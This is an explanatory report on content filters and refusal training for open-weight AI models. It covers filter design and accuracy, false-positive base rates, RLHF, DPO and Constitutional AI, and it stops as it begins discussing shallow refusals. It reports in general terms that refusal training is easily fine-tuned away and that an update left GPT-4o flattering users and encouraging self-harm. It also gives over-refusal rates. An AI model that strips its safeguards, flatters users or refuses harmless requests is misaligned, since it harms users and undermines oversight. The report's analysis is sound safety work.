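# Content filtering, alignment and value deviation in early-stage open-source generative models: the technical controls, their gaps and their regulation

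## What are open-source generative models, and what is an early-stage release?

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of existing examples to produce new text, images, audio or video. Anyone can download an open-source generative model and run it on their own or rented hardware. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Developers of both kinds try to block harmful output and steer the values expressed in a model's answers. A downloaded model includes only the controls contained in the downloaded file.

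### Weights, training and generation

The core of a generative model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. A text model takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most image models instead start from random noise and turn it into an image over many steps, but they also run on a file of weights.

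The weights start out random and get their useful values from training. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

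Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant and to teach it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All of these steps change the same weights, so the model file has no separate safety component that a developer could lock.

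The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The report also points out that being able to download a model doesn't always mean being able to run it at home.

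### Open-weight and open-source

Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can read, rebuild and change it. Most "open-source" models offer less, because their developers publish the weights but usually keep the training data and code private. This is why Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the term an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* uses the more exact term, "open-weight".

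The meaning of "open-source" is not settled, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats weights, datasets, code, documentation and licence as separate components, any of which a developer can publish or hold back. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) considers only the licence, and counts a model as "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence such as Apache or MIT, even if its training data is secret. The difference matters for safety because outsiders who have the weights can run, test and alter a model, but without the training data they cannot directly check a developer's statement that it removed dangerous material before training.

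### From developer to user

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters, went through several hands before it reached many of its users.

Before release, Moonshot alone could see the training data and change the weights. A developer can also offer its model through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. As Solaiman and colleagues note, the developer can then monitor use, limit it and block accounts. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot opened API access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The period before the weights are published can serve as what Casper and colleagues call staged deployment, in which a developer widens access step by step and adjusts the safeguards along the way.

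Developers usually upload them to a hosting platform, a site that stores and distributes models. The largest is Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put K3.1 Pro there. The platform can inspect the files, count downloads and take a page down, but it cannot see what happens to a copy on someone else's machine. Casper and colleagues write that such platforms also struggle to find and remove models that break their content policies, with perhaps thousands of new uploads a day.

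The downstream developer can change everything in the file. For Kimi K2.5, that developer was Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued K2.5's pretraining on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model, Composer 2, came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

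Moonshot did know about this use, through a contract. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that Cursor worked through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, under an authorised commercial partnership. The weights themselves send no usage data to their developer.

The application comes next, and its operator decides what the model may access or change and whether a filter checks its output. Cursor, for example, puts a system message (standing instructions that the user did not write) before each request and gives the model tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web.

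End users know the least about the model they are using. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, and VentureBeat reports that an outside developer found the model's name within hours by inspecting the product's network traffic. More generally, Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide content filters and that the model underneath can change without notice. A user of such a product who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it comes from the original developer's training, the second company's training or a filter.

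The path can also be much shorter. A person who downloads the weights and runs the model at home is the downstream developer, operator and user at once, and nobody else sees how they use it.

### What a developer gives up at release

Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight models differ from closed ones in three ways, in that they can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". What filters, training and law can achieve after a release depends on these three properties.

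Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safeguards. It can happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. Deliberate tampering is also common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Hardware limits who can run the largest open models without oversight. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost at least $200,000, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters. Most people who want a model of that size will rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor and block them much as a closed developer would. Small models, however, run on a personal computer, and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models on consumer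 hardware match the frontier in a year or less.

The third property has no such limit. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them.

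### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is built into the model's weights, such as a trained refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge. A system-level safeguard runs outside the model, such as a content filter that scores prompts and outputs against a policy, an account check, or monitoring for misuse. People who download the weights get the model-level safeguards with them, but system-level safeguards apply only if the new operator installs them. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published filter models to accompany their open-weight models, but anyone running the main model can leave the filter out.

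Moonshot said it took a model-level measure for K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The effect is hard to judge from outside, but the model Moonshot was offering in October was still much better at security work than its predecessor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its index of cybersecurity tasks, up from 41% for Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

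A safeguard trained into a model's weights is not necessarily durable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. Any later operator can still use system-level safeguards. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an operator grants the model. Release moves responsibility for that system from one developer to everyone who runs a copy.

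Both kinds of safeguard are also used to keep a model's answers in line with chosen values. Value deviation is the gap between the values a model's outputs express and the values it was meant to follow, whoever set them. A developer, a downstream company and a government may each want the model to follow different values, so the same answer can be a deviation by one standard and correct by another.

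### Early-stage releases

"Early-stage release" has no standard definition. This report uses the term for a model released before its safeguards are mature. Typical cases are a base model, a preview version, and the first model from a developer that has published no safety framework. Because the definition depends on safeguards rather than abilities, even one of the most capable models can count as early-stage.

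A base model is the simplest case of an early-stage release, because it has not yet been trained to refuse requests. Researchers and companies often want it in that state so they can train it further themselves.

Money and time are bigger factors with finished models. A small team that has just trained its first large model has few people to spare for safety testing and an uncertain reward for doing it. Casper and colleagues describe companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models as limited, partly because any safeguard will withstand only some degree of modification. A developer that filters its training data badly may also discover the mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

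Release schedules leave little time for that. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, in October. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June and had replaced it with GLM-5.3 by mid-October. The newsletter Interconnects describes the open-model field as "brutally competitive" and far more crowded than the closed one, where it counts four substantive providers. Developers can also have a commercial reason to publish weights quickly. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could host the model on their own machines.

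Large companies also disclose little, so small teams are only part of the explanation. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. For six of them, it mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in three sentences or fewer. It mentioned training to resist tampering for none of them, and included a test of fine-tuning the model for harm only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers may do more than they document, but this evidence suggests that early-stage and mature releases differ in degree, and that protection against modification was rare in both.

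### The field in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest overall score, and Z.ai's GLM series and DeepSeek's V4 series also rank near the top. The strongest American model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Chinese open-weight models also made up seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

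How far these models trail the closed ones depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, but on this measure a model's lag grows by one day every day. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their internal models is probably larger.

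Three months may also be an underestimate because developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on secret ones.

In cybersecurity, the lag is longer than Raschka's general figure for Kimi. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two used different tests, so the higher October number does not show that the gap has widened again. Both estimates came before the release of K3.1 Pro's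 weights. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before abilities now available only behind a closed developer's controls may become available without them.

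## How do content filters work, and what happens to them when a model is downloaded?

Most current content filters, which check prompts and outputs against a policy, are themselves language models, usually much smaller than the model they protect.

Operators often run a filter twice, first on the prompt, to catch requests that break their rules, and then on the model's answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a mapping of open safety tools that grew out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, describes both checks. Checking prompts alone isn't enough, because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer. Checking only the answers would catch that case, but the model would have to generate the whole answer before the filter could stop it.

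### From a written policy to a blocked request

Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a useful example because its developers published most of the details.

The operator starts with a policy, a written statement of what to block. Shieldstral takes the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and an instruction that sets the context and the strictness.

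The filter learns to answer such questions from labelled examples, which are texts paired with the right answer. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained the filter in *Shieldstral* on about 54 million examples. Most came from public datasets, which define harm in different ways and contain mistakes. The team converted everything into yes/no questions and dropped examples where another language model disagreed with the label. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each one broke a particular rule but not a closely related one. They paired each rewritten text with one question whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no". This pushes the filter to learn what each rule covers, and not just a general idea of unsafe text.

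When the trained filter receives a text, it computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is about 0.88.

The operator then needs a threshold. The filter's documentation page, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, uses 0.5, so an application treats any text that scores above that as a violation. The application can reply with a standard refusal or send the case to a human reviewer. A prompt that scores lower goes to the main model, and the model's answer goes through the same steps before the user sees it.

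### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and written policies

The oldest kind of filter is a keyword list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. It is fast and easy to inspect, and Chinese regulation still relies on it in part. But it can't account for meaning. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of automated moderators, gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur for a list to match. A list can also block harmless text, such as a question about how to treat an overdose if "overdose" is a listed word.

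A trained classifier learns from examples, so it can flag a hostile sentence made of ordinary words. It can also learn accidental patterns. François and colleagues describe how early versions of Google's Perspective API, a widely used comment filter, rated comments containing words like "Muslim" or "gay" as more toxic, because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Many classifiers have a fixed set of harm categories, and changing the set means retraining. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set can suit every product, since the same text may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

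The newest filters take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, both work this way. But someone has to write a good policy. gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default one, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing filter, tests it with a policy written for that purpose. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that its own filter, also of this type, may label a harm as safe if the current policy doesn't mention it. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges.

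gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This lets an operator see why it blocked something, but it takes more time and computing power. TechInformed reports OpenAI's own caveat that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

### The open filters and how well they score

Meta released the first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, in 2023. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the training data of common filters, Meta trained it on about 14,000 examples. Llama Guard 3 followed in 2024 with 13 harm categories. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) comes in three sizes and covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. gpt-oss-safeguard comes in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter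 versions. Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Developers usually report a filter's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect filter scores 100. The figures below come from Mistral's documentation page. They include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard because it also does well in independent tests.

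| Filter | English prompts (WildGuardTest) | Answers to English prompts (WildGuardTest) | Prompts in 17 languages (PolyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 88.1 | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.3 | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.2 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.3 | 66.8 | 62.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 46.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 |

Mistral was testing its own product against competitors, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents another filter, reports similar results for model answers. Its average scores are 83.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 80.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 62.3 for ShieldGemma 9B.

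ShieldGemma's scores are low partly because its policy covers four kinds of harm and many of the test items fall outside them. In another test, Calvi and colleagues gave adaptable filters a specific question for each type of harm. ShieldGemma 9B then scored 87.4 on physical harm, while Llama Guard 4, which uses fixed categories, scored 55.1. So an operator can't tell from an overall F1 score whether a filter is weak or applies a different policy.

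Hu's comparison, which was independent of the filters' developers, tested four dedicated filters on about 1,200 items from six public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. All four filters wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the six general-purpose language models that Hu gave the same task, which averaged 32.9%.

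Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) got much better results in *BELLS-O*, which tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Qwen3Guard 8B did best on prompts, catching 94.9% of the harmful ones without flagging any harmless ones, in about 0.19 seconds per prompt. gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose open model that the team simply instructed to act as a filter, caught 93.5% but took 0.72 seconds.

The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of test items. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, while Hu's benchmarks include many, such as harmless prompts that look dangerous. The high scores therefore show that good filters can recognise obvious requests, but are little evidence of how well they handle ambiguous ones.

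Waibl and colleagues also found a subtler problem with such tests. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the rest. They had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and suspected that the small model was detecting the other's writing style. After they paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. Many filter developers use language models to write their test data, so this could inflate other results too.

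### Other languages and other media

The mapping by François and colleagues lists 20 open filters and related tools, and 13 of them support only English. Most of the others come from Meta and cover eight languages. One tool accepts images and none accepts speech or video, although the mapping mentions a separate voice filter released by the games company Roblox.

Newer filters support more languages, but unevenly. Shieldstral officially supports 12. In tests by Calvi and colleagues, its F1 score for prompts was 91.4 in English, 83.5 in Chinese and 77.9 in Arabic, which are all officially supported, but 55.5 in Indonesian, which isn't. WildGuard, an older filter trained on English, scored 91.4 in English and 33.5 in Arabic. The problem is smaller with model answers, where Shieldstral scored 94.1 in Indonesian. An operator serving Indonesian users would therefore benefit more from filtering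 the model's answers than from filtering prompts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests an explanation. A filter may understand another language well but never have been trained to distinguish harmful from harmless text in that language.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters in ten African languages. The test was built from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts from six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a set of rules, and other language models wrote conversations that either followed or broke the rules. The researchers then machine-translated the rules and conversations and discarded poor translations.

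The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 with everything in English, 85 with only the conversations in an African language, and 78 with both the conversations and the rules in an African language. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 95, 81 and 52 under the same conditions. Operators may therefore get better results by keeping the rules in English even when their users write in another language. Llama Guard 3 fell from 50 to 38, but it has fixed categories and couldn't apply the custom rules properly even in English. Translation errors may account for some of these drops, since the team checked only a sample by hand.

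Developers are looking for ways to make filters cover more languages without collecting examples in all of them. *CREST* (2025) describes a small filter trained on 13 languages, which its developers chose to represent 100, hoping that what it learns will carry over to similar languages. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes multilingual results, but they measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, and OpenAI notes that they don't directly assess how well it applies a policy.

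Mixed media is another gap. Shieldstral accepts text and images together, and averaged 83.8 on three image-related tests, all in English. Its training data has about ten times as many text examples from public datasets as examples with images, because unsafe images are much harder to collect. The labelling rule counted a combined item as unsafe if either the picture or the text was unsafe, so a harmless picture and a harmless caption that are threatening only when combined would count as safe.

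### Why most blocks can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a filter that scores well on tests can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter blocks 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 blocks are correct.

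The operator can change the filter's threshold. The rates in the first and last rows below are made up but plausible, and show how the same filter would handle the same requests at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
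| Lower | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Lowering the threshold blocks 40 more harmful requests but also 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each additional harmful request blocked. Raising it blocks 8,991 fewer harmless requests but lets through 150 more harmful ones, or one for about every 60 harmless requests no longer blocked.

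Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Hu expresses this as a formula for the average cost per request:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the share of harmful requests that get through, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, the higher threshold is better than the original unless a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower one is better only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad. That could easily be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of rude language, so a separate threshold for each type of harm makes sense.

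A filter's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, can be much lower in use than on a test. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that a small prompt filter wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Its test precision is 91.8%, which implies that about a third of the test prompts were harmful. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 2%. The real figure should be higher, because everyday requests are probably easier to judge than test prompts, but the test precision is still a poor guide to it.

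In the best result from Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged none of their 300 harmless prompts. But a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. The test therefore can't rule out the 1% rate used in the example above, which led to 9,990 wrongly blocked requests.

Scores need the same correction for how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that, on a test where half the items are harmful, 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds for a text with that score fall to 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. An operator who reads the score as the chance that a request is harmful will greatly overestimate that chance.

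Over-blocking can harm users. François and colleagues note that a standard refusal can do harm in a high-risk situation, such as when someone needs urgent help. The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. In one of Hu's examples, two general-purpose models flagged a person's description of coming out to their parents as unsafe. The Perspective API had a similar problem with languages, rating German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

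Filtering both inputs and outputs blocks more harmless requests than using one filter. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, nearly 2% of harmless requests will fail. Human review helps, but at one minute per case, checking the 10,940 blocks in the example would take about 182 hours.

### What happens after a download

A filter is a system-level safeguard, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai can protect only on its own servers.

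Publishing a filter alongside the model doesn't change this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that external safeguards "can be trivially disabled". Operators who install a filter still choose its policy and threshold, so it can block very little.

The developer also can no longer keep the filter up to date. If people find a new way to misuse a closed model, its developer can adjust the filter for all users at once. With an open filter, every operator has to install the new version. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the filter is available only for self-hosting, so Mistral doesn't run it for customers through an API.

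Filters are still useful for open models. The UK AI Security Institute lists three benefits: they protect against accidental harm, they protect against unsophisticated misuse, and they give downstream developers safeguards to build into their products. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot on an open model has good reason to stop it from giving dangerous medical advice. The chatbot's users can't switch off the company's filter because they don't control the server. The same applies to anyone who rents access to a model from a hosting company that filters requests.

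Ready-made filters also save these companies a lot of work. Calvi and colleagues tested the small model underneath Shieldstral before any safety training, and it flagged no violations. Training on public datasets raised its F1 score on that test to 61.1, and adding the purpose-written examples raised it to 84.4. A small company would struggle to collect millions of examples itself, but it can download the finished filter and use it commercially for free. gpt-oss-safeguard has the same permissive licence, while Llama Guard has a licence written by Meta and ShieldGemma has one written by Google.

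The mapping by François and colleagues covers other free tools that developers can combine with a filter. Some remove names and card numbers from text, some detect attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and some compare images with databases of known child abuse material. There are gaps at every stage. For example, few tools exist for fine-tuning a model for child safety or for monitoring a model in use. The team also found no open benchmark for testing whether a model is safe for children.

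Combining these parts is still difficult. Most closed models come with filters built into the API, while a developer using an open model has to choose a filter, write or adapt a policy, set the threshold and test the result in each language. The filter also needs memory, which can be scarce on a phone, and delays every answer. François and colleagues found that developers had little practical guidance on any of this and recommended a "cookbook" to help them.

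## How is a model trained to refuse and to follow values, and does the training survive modification?

A trained refusal comes with the downloaded weights, unlike a content filter. Developers train refusals with the same methods they use to teach a model to follow instructions and express particular values. Anyone who later changes the weights can weaken this training, sometimes without meaning to.

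### Learning from demonstrations and rankings

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. In refusal training, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would tend to refuse everything.

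Good demonstrations take time to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early assistant built on its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, OpenAI trained the main model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

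A reward model learns scores from rankings through a formula that links the two. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B)

The same formula turns Shieldstral's "yes" and "no" numbers into a filter score. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The reinforcement learning stage also penalizes moving far from the supervised model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

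The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text, but it did no better on tests of social bias. It also scored lower on some standard language tests, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this decline by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last stage of training. They say the method teaches the values of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

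### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. For one pair of answers, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

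The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred (the "winner") and y_l is the one they rejected (the "loser").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model is normally a copy from before this stage, and its weights stay fixed.
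- β is a positive number that controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The full loss is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio for the preferred answer is +2 and the log-ratio for the rejected answer is −1. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The number inside σ, called the margin, is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69.

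The reward model can disappear because of a result about the reinforcement learning stage. For any reward r, the model that best balances a high reward against staying near the reference satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the preference formula, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining terms are probabilities that the two models can compute.

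Training also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The weight is σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the example. If the model strongly favoured the rejected answer, with a margin of −3, the weight would be about 0.95.

For safety training, the preferred answer to a harmful request would be a refusal and the rejected answer would be a harmful reply. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, even though both answers have become less likely in the first case. The formula does not require the model to lose the knowledge it would need to write the rejected answer.

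### Training on written principles

Another drawback of human rankings is that tens of thousands of separate judgements don't add up to a rule anyone can read. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with about ten written principles. The method, developed at Anthropic, starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. In one example, the first answer gives made-up advice on getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewrite explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The process can repeat several times with different principles. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

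The second stage works like InstructGPT's, except that an AI model compares the answers. Given a prompt, two answers and a principle, it chooses the answer that fits the principle better. A preference model is trained on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, and it then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

People who compared the results preferred Bai and colleagues' assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The earlier assistants often gave evasive answers because raters had rewarded evasiveness. The researchers wanted theirs to explain its objections instead. They admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that automating the judgements could make decisions harder to see.

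In a follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how detailed the principles need to be. They trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that both general and specific principles are useful. Written rules also guide open-weight models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests in accordance with the company's safety policies.

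*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of training on three base models: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and a preference method related to DPO. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, that the model answered. The second is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that it refused.

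| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training gave the lowest rates of harmful answers, but the preference-trained models refused about a third of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on Gemma. These differences may not come from the method alone, because the preference-trained models learned from a different set of about 11,000 prompts, while the others learned from 20,000. On a separate set of 2,000 disguised requests, the preference-trained Llama and Qwen models still answered about a fifth.

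### Why a trained refusal can be shallow

All these methods train a model to produce particular outputs, either by rewarding them or by giving the model examples to imitate. A model can learn this without losing the ability to produce unwanted outputs, and early evidence suggested that it usually keeps that ability.

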